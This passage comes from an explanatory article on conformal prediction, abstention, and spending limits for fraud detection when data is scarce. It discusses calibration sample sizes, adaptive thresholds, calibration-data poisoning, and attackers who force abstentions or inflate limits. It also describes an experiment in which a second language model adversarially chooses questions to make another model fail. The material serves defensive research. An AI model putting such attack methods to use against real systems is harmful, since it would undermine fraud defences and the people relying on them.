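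The weak point is the probability estimate p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and early estimates usually do. Abstention also doesn't prevent mistakes that the system makes with high confidence.

### How many cases a guarantee needs

Conformal prediction controls errors without relying on the model's own probabilities. The system gives a set of possible answers, which is larger when it knows less. A set with one answer is a decision, and a set with every possible answer amounts to abstaining. Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, describe the standard version:

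1. Take n calibration cases, which have known answers and which the model didn't train on.
2. Measure how far the model's prediction was from the right answer in each.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick number (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where a is the acceptable error rate.
4. For a new case, include every answer that is no further from the prediction than that.

Suppose a detector has forecast an employee's daily downloads for nine days, with a largest error of 14 files, and it forecasts 40 for tomorrow. With a = 10%, step 3 gives the ninth-smallest error, which is 14, so the range is 26 to 54 files. If tomorrow is like the other days, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so there is a one in ten chance that it is the largest and the count falls outside the range.

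With only eight days of data, step 3 calls for a ninth error that doesn't exist, so the range has to include everything. A finite range needs

n ≥ 1/a − 1

or 9 cases for an error rate of 10% and 99 for 1%. If each day counted as one case, the longest Sentinel training period, 21 days, would allow an error rate of about 4.5% but nothing lower.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the system might have received, so coverage with any one small set can fall well below the target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets led to predictions that included the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none did. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues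 (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, found that about 46% of sets of 100 cases miss the 90% target, though only about 10% fall below 86%.

They propose picking a larger error in step 3, so that the particular calibration set meets the target with a chosen confidence. Even the largest of n errors falls short with probability (1 − a)^n, so this takes about three times as many cases:

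| Acceptable error rate | Cases for a finite range | Cases to meet the rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Rare events require far more data than the table indicates. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a system that labels every payment legitimate is right 99.8% of the time but misses every fraud. To miss at most 10% of frauds, an operator would have to calibrate on frauds alone. Collecting the nine confirmed frauds needed would take about 4,500 payments, plus the time it takes for labels to arrive.

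### Calibration data from another context

These guarantees require exchangeability, meaning the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to have arrived in any order. An operator can avoid the wait by calibrating on other customers, but a new customer may be different. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve and are twice as spread out for the new customer. Ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time then contain it only 59% of the time, and more data from the old customers won't help.

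A guarantee about the average error rate can also fail to protect against attackers. If 5% of accounts are fraudulent, a system that is allowed a 10% error rate could misclassify every fraudulent account and still meet its target.

Attackers can also tamper with the calibration data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) studies an attacker who alters a limited number of calibration cases to make the sets miss the right answer more often. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also considers attackers who make the sets larger, which pushes the system towards abstaining. Enlarging the sets is easiest early on, when there are few calibration cases. With nine cases and a = 10%, the largest error sets the range, so one false case can widen it as far as the attacker likes. With 99 cases, the attacker has to corrupt ten to do the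 same.

### Adjusting the error level after each case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. Their method uses an adjustable level in place of a in step 3 and changes it after each case:

new level = old level + γ × (a − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the right answer was outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger. Whatever the data, the average error rate after T cases differs from a by at most

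(max(starting level, 1 − starting level) + γ) / (γT)

With a target and starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. At T = 100 it is 1.81, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. At T = 10,000 it is 0.018.

The 181 comes from the possibility that the system is too cautious and makes too few errors. For errors above the target, the same derivation gives (starting level + γ)/(γT), which is only 21/T:

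| Cases (T) | Bound in both directions | Bound on errors above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

An attacker who could make every set miss would therefore succeed 23 times in a row. The level is then below zero and the set includes every answer, so the attacker can cause only about one miss in ten from then on. An attacker who waits for easy cases first can cause a longer run of misses. Each easy case raises the level by 0.0005, so 200 of them raise it from 0.1 to 0.2, which allows 45 misses in a row. The guarantee still holds, because the easy cases count towards the average.

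A larger step size shortens the run of misses but makes the prediction sets fluctuate more. With γ = 0.05, the run falls from 21 to 3. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version of the method that tunes the step size automatically.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share price volatility. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they show four for which a fixed level clearly failed. The adaptive method's error rate over two-year periods stayed close to 10% for all four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But the method started with 1,250 trading days of data, so this tested how it adjusts to change rather than how it starts with almost no data.

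### Errors among the answered cases

A system can have a low error rate over all cases but a high one among the cases it answers. Suppose a fraud detector checks 1,000 payments and abstains on 500 by returning both "honest" and "fraud". One of those labels must be right, so abstentions never count as errors. If the detector makes 100 errors, they are all among the 500 payments it answered, so its error rate is 10% overall but 20% on those payments.

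Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, deal with this by updating the threshold only after answered cases. The guarantee then tightens with the number of answers, so it takes longer to improve when a system abstains often. With the paper's recommended default step sizes, the worst-case bound still allows an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the target after 10,000 answers.

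This kind of system can also freeze. If it makes enough errors, its threshold may rise so high that it answers nothing, and since it learns only from its answers, it never starts again. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method that keeps a worst-case guarantee and still gives useful answers carries this risk, though freezing was rare in their simulations. They suggest restarting a frozen system, but an attacker who can cause the errors could then force repeated restarts, each returning the system to the period before it has adjusted.

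### Tests with an adversary and after a sudden change

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that either answers a question or says it doesn't know. Users only indicate whether an answer was right. The method, ExAUL, treats 1,000 confidence thresholds as the options of a bandit algorithm. Each answer provides feedback on many thresholds. For example, if the model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have allowed that answer. This shared feedback makes the regret bound about 32 times smaller.

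In one experiment, a second language model played the adversary, using the system's past decisions to choose questions that would make it fail. At first the adversary asked only hard questions, and the system responded by abstaining often. The adversary then mixed hard questions on which the system's model was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. Across 15,000 questions, ExAUL still kept the error rate among its answers below the 20% target.

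In other tests, the error rate ended above the target. In simulated conversations with a target of 10%, it fell steadily but was still about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for a model that always answered. When 80% of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, GPT-5.4 ended with an error rate of 13.8% against a target of 10%. The worst-case guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence, allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 11 percentage points after 15,000 questions, even if the system answers all of them.

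In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) simulated how a system recovers after a sudden change. The system had to succeed in half of 2,000 rounds at the lowest cost. One option always succeeded and cost 1, another always failed and cost nothing, and the third, which cost 0.05, succeeded except between rounds 800 and 1,300.

One new method keeps a running penalty that rises after failures and falls after successes. A higher penalty makes reliable options more attractive, and when it reaches a limit, the system must take the option that always succeeds. A standard method caps the penalty at the same limit but keeps choosing whichever option looks best. It stayed with a less reliable option throughout the bad period because of that option's good record, and never made up for the failures. The new method failed about 80 times in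 a row, by a rough calculation, before it switched options and then returned to the target.

They repeated the comparison with real images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The system could return the 5, 10, 20 or 50 most likely labels, all 100, or none, and had to include the right label 80% of the time. At first the right label was always among the top five. After the change it was ranked 80th or lower, so only the full list included it. The new method quickly got back to 80%, while the standard one stayed below it for a long time. Because a list of all 100 labels contains no information, the new method met its target by in effect abstaining on most images. An attacker who could cause such a change could therefore make the system nearly useless.

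### Spending limits and holds for new accounts

Limiting exposure works even when a system can't tell an attacker from an honest newcomer. Payment companies and marketplaces commonly cap what a new account can spend or withdraw, delay its first payouts, or ask for more proof of identity before a large transaction.

Under Chow's rule, the limit above which a payment should be checked rises as a merchant makes more honest payments. In the example with $5 checks, an approved fraud costs the full payment, so if the probability of fraud is p, a check is worthwhile for payments above 5/p dollars. For a new merchant with the Beta(1, 19) prior, that limit is $100. Each honest payment raises it by $5, so it reaches $200 after 20 payments and $600 after 100.

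When labels arrive late, losses can build up under a daily spending limit. If an account can spend $100 a day and the first label arrives after 30 days, a fraudster can take $3,000 before the system learns anything. Capping the account's total spending until the first labels arrive prevents this. Like any per-account limit, the cap protects a company only if new identities are hard to get.

Delaying payouts to merchants gives fraud labels time to arrive before the money leaves. If a company pays a merchant 30 days after each sale, many customers will have disputed fraudulent payments by then. But an honest merchant who sells $1,000 a day will have $30,000 tied up. Holding back only 10% of each payment for 30 days reduces that to $3,000, but leaves the other 90% exposed.

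A customer's being new is, by itself, a poor reason to check a payment. In the Coinbase data described at the start, fraud was no more common among first payments than among later ones, so checking every first payment would have delayed every new customer and caught about as much fraud as checking the same number of payments at random.

### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker who wants to disrupt a service can try to make the system abstain. The hard questions in Lee and colleagues' experiment did this, but the study didn't count abstentions as successes for the adversary because its main goal was to limit wrong answers. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) uses a broader measure, in which an adversary can do damage by causing either a wrong answer or a rejection.

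If the system sends the cases it abstains on to human reviewers, an attacker can also overload them. Suppose the reviewers can check 100 payments a day and normally receive 80, eight of them fraudulent. An attacker adds 920 harmless payments that look suspicious. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they now check one in ten and find fewer than one of the eight frauds on average. The system has to approve or refuse the other 900 payments without a check, so it either lets frauds through or turns away honest customers.

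*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) sets a fixed limit on the share of cases where the classifier can abstain, for settings where abstentions can only be processed so fast. The limit protects reviewers from overload, but an attacker can still use up the allowed abstentions. An operator could also limit the number of reviews for each account or group of linked accounts, which would force the attacker to spread the payments over many identities.

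### Attackers who wait for the limits to rise

When a limit rises with good behaviour, an attacker can fake good behaviour to raise it, and more evidence of the same kind only makes the final fraud larger. In the example above, each honest payment raises the limit by $5. If an attacker can make payments between their own accounts for 30 cents each in fees, 200 of them cost $60 and raise the limit from $100 to $1,100.

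The attack is profitable because a higher limit costs less to earn than it is worth. The company can change this by counting only payments to established merchants, or by giving small payments little weight as evidence about large ones. Under a stricter rule, it would raise the limit only by the profit it had already made from the account, much as the poker programs risk only what an opponent has given away. That profit would include only payments that customers could no longer dispute. If the account then turned fraudulent and took the full limit, the company's net loss would be no more than the starting limit.

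That rule would raise honest customers' limits very slowly. If the company earns 1% on each payment, a customer needs $100,000 in settled payments to raise the limit by $1,000. Most would need another way to qualify for a higher limit, such as a deposit or a stronger identity check.
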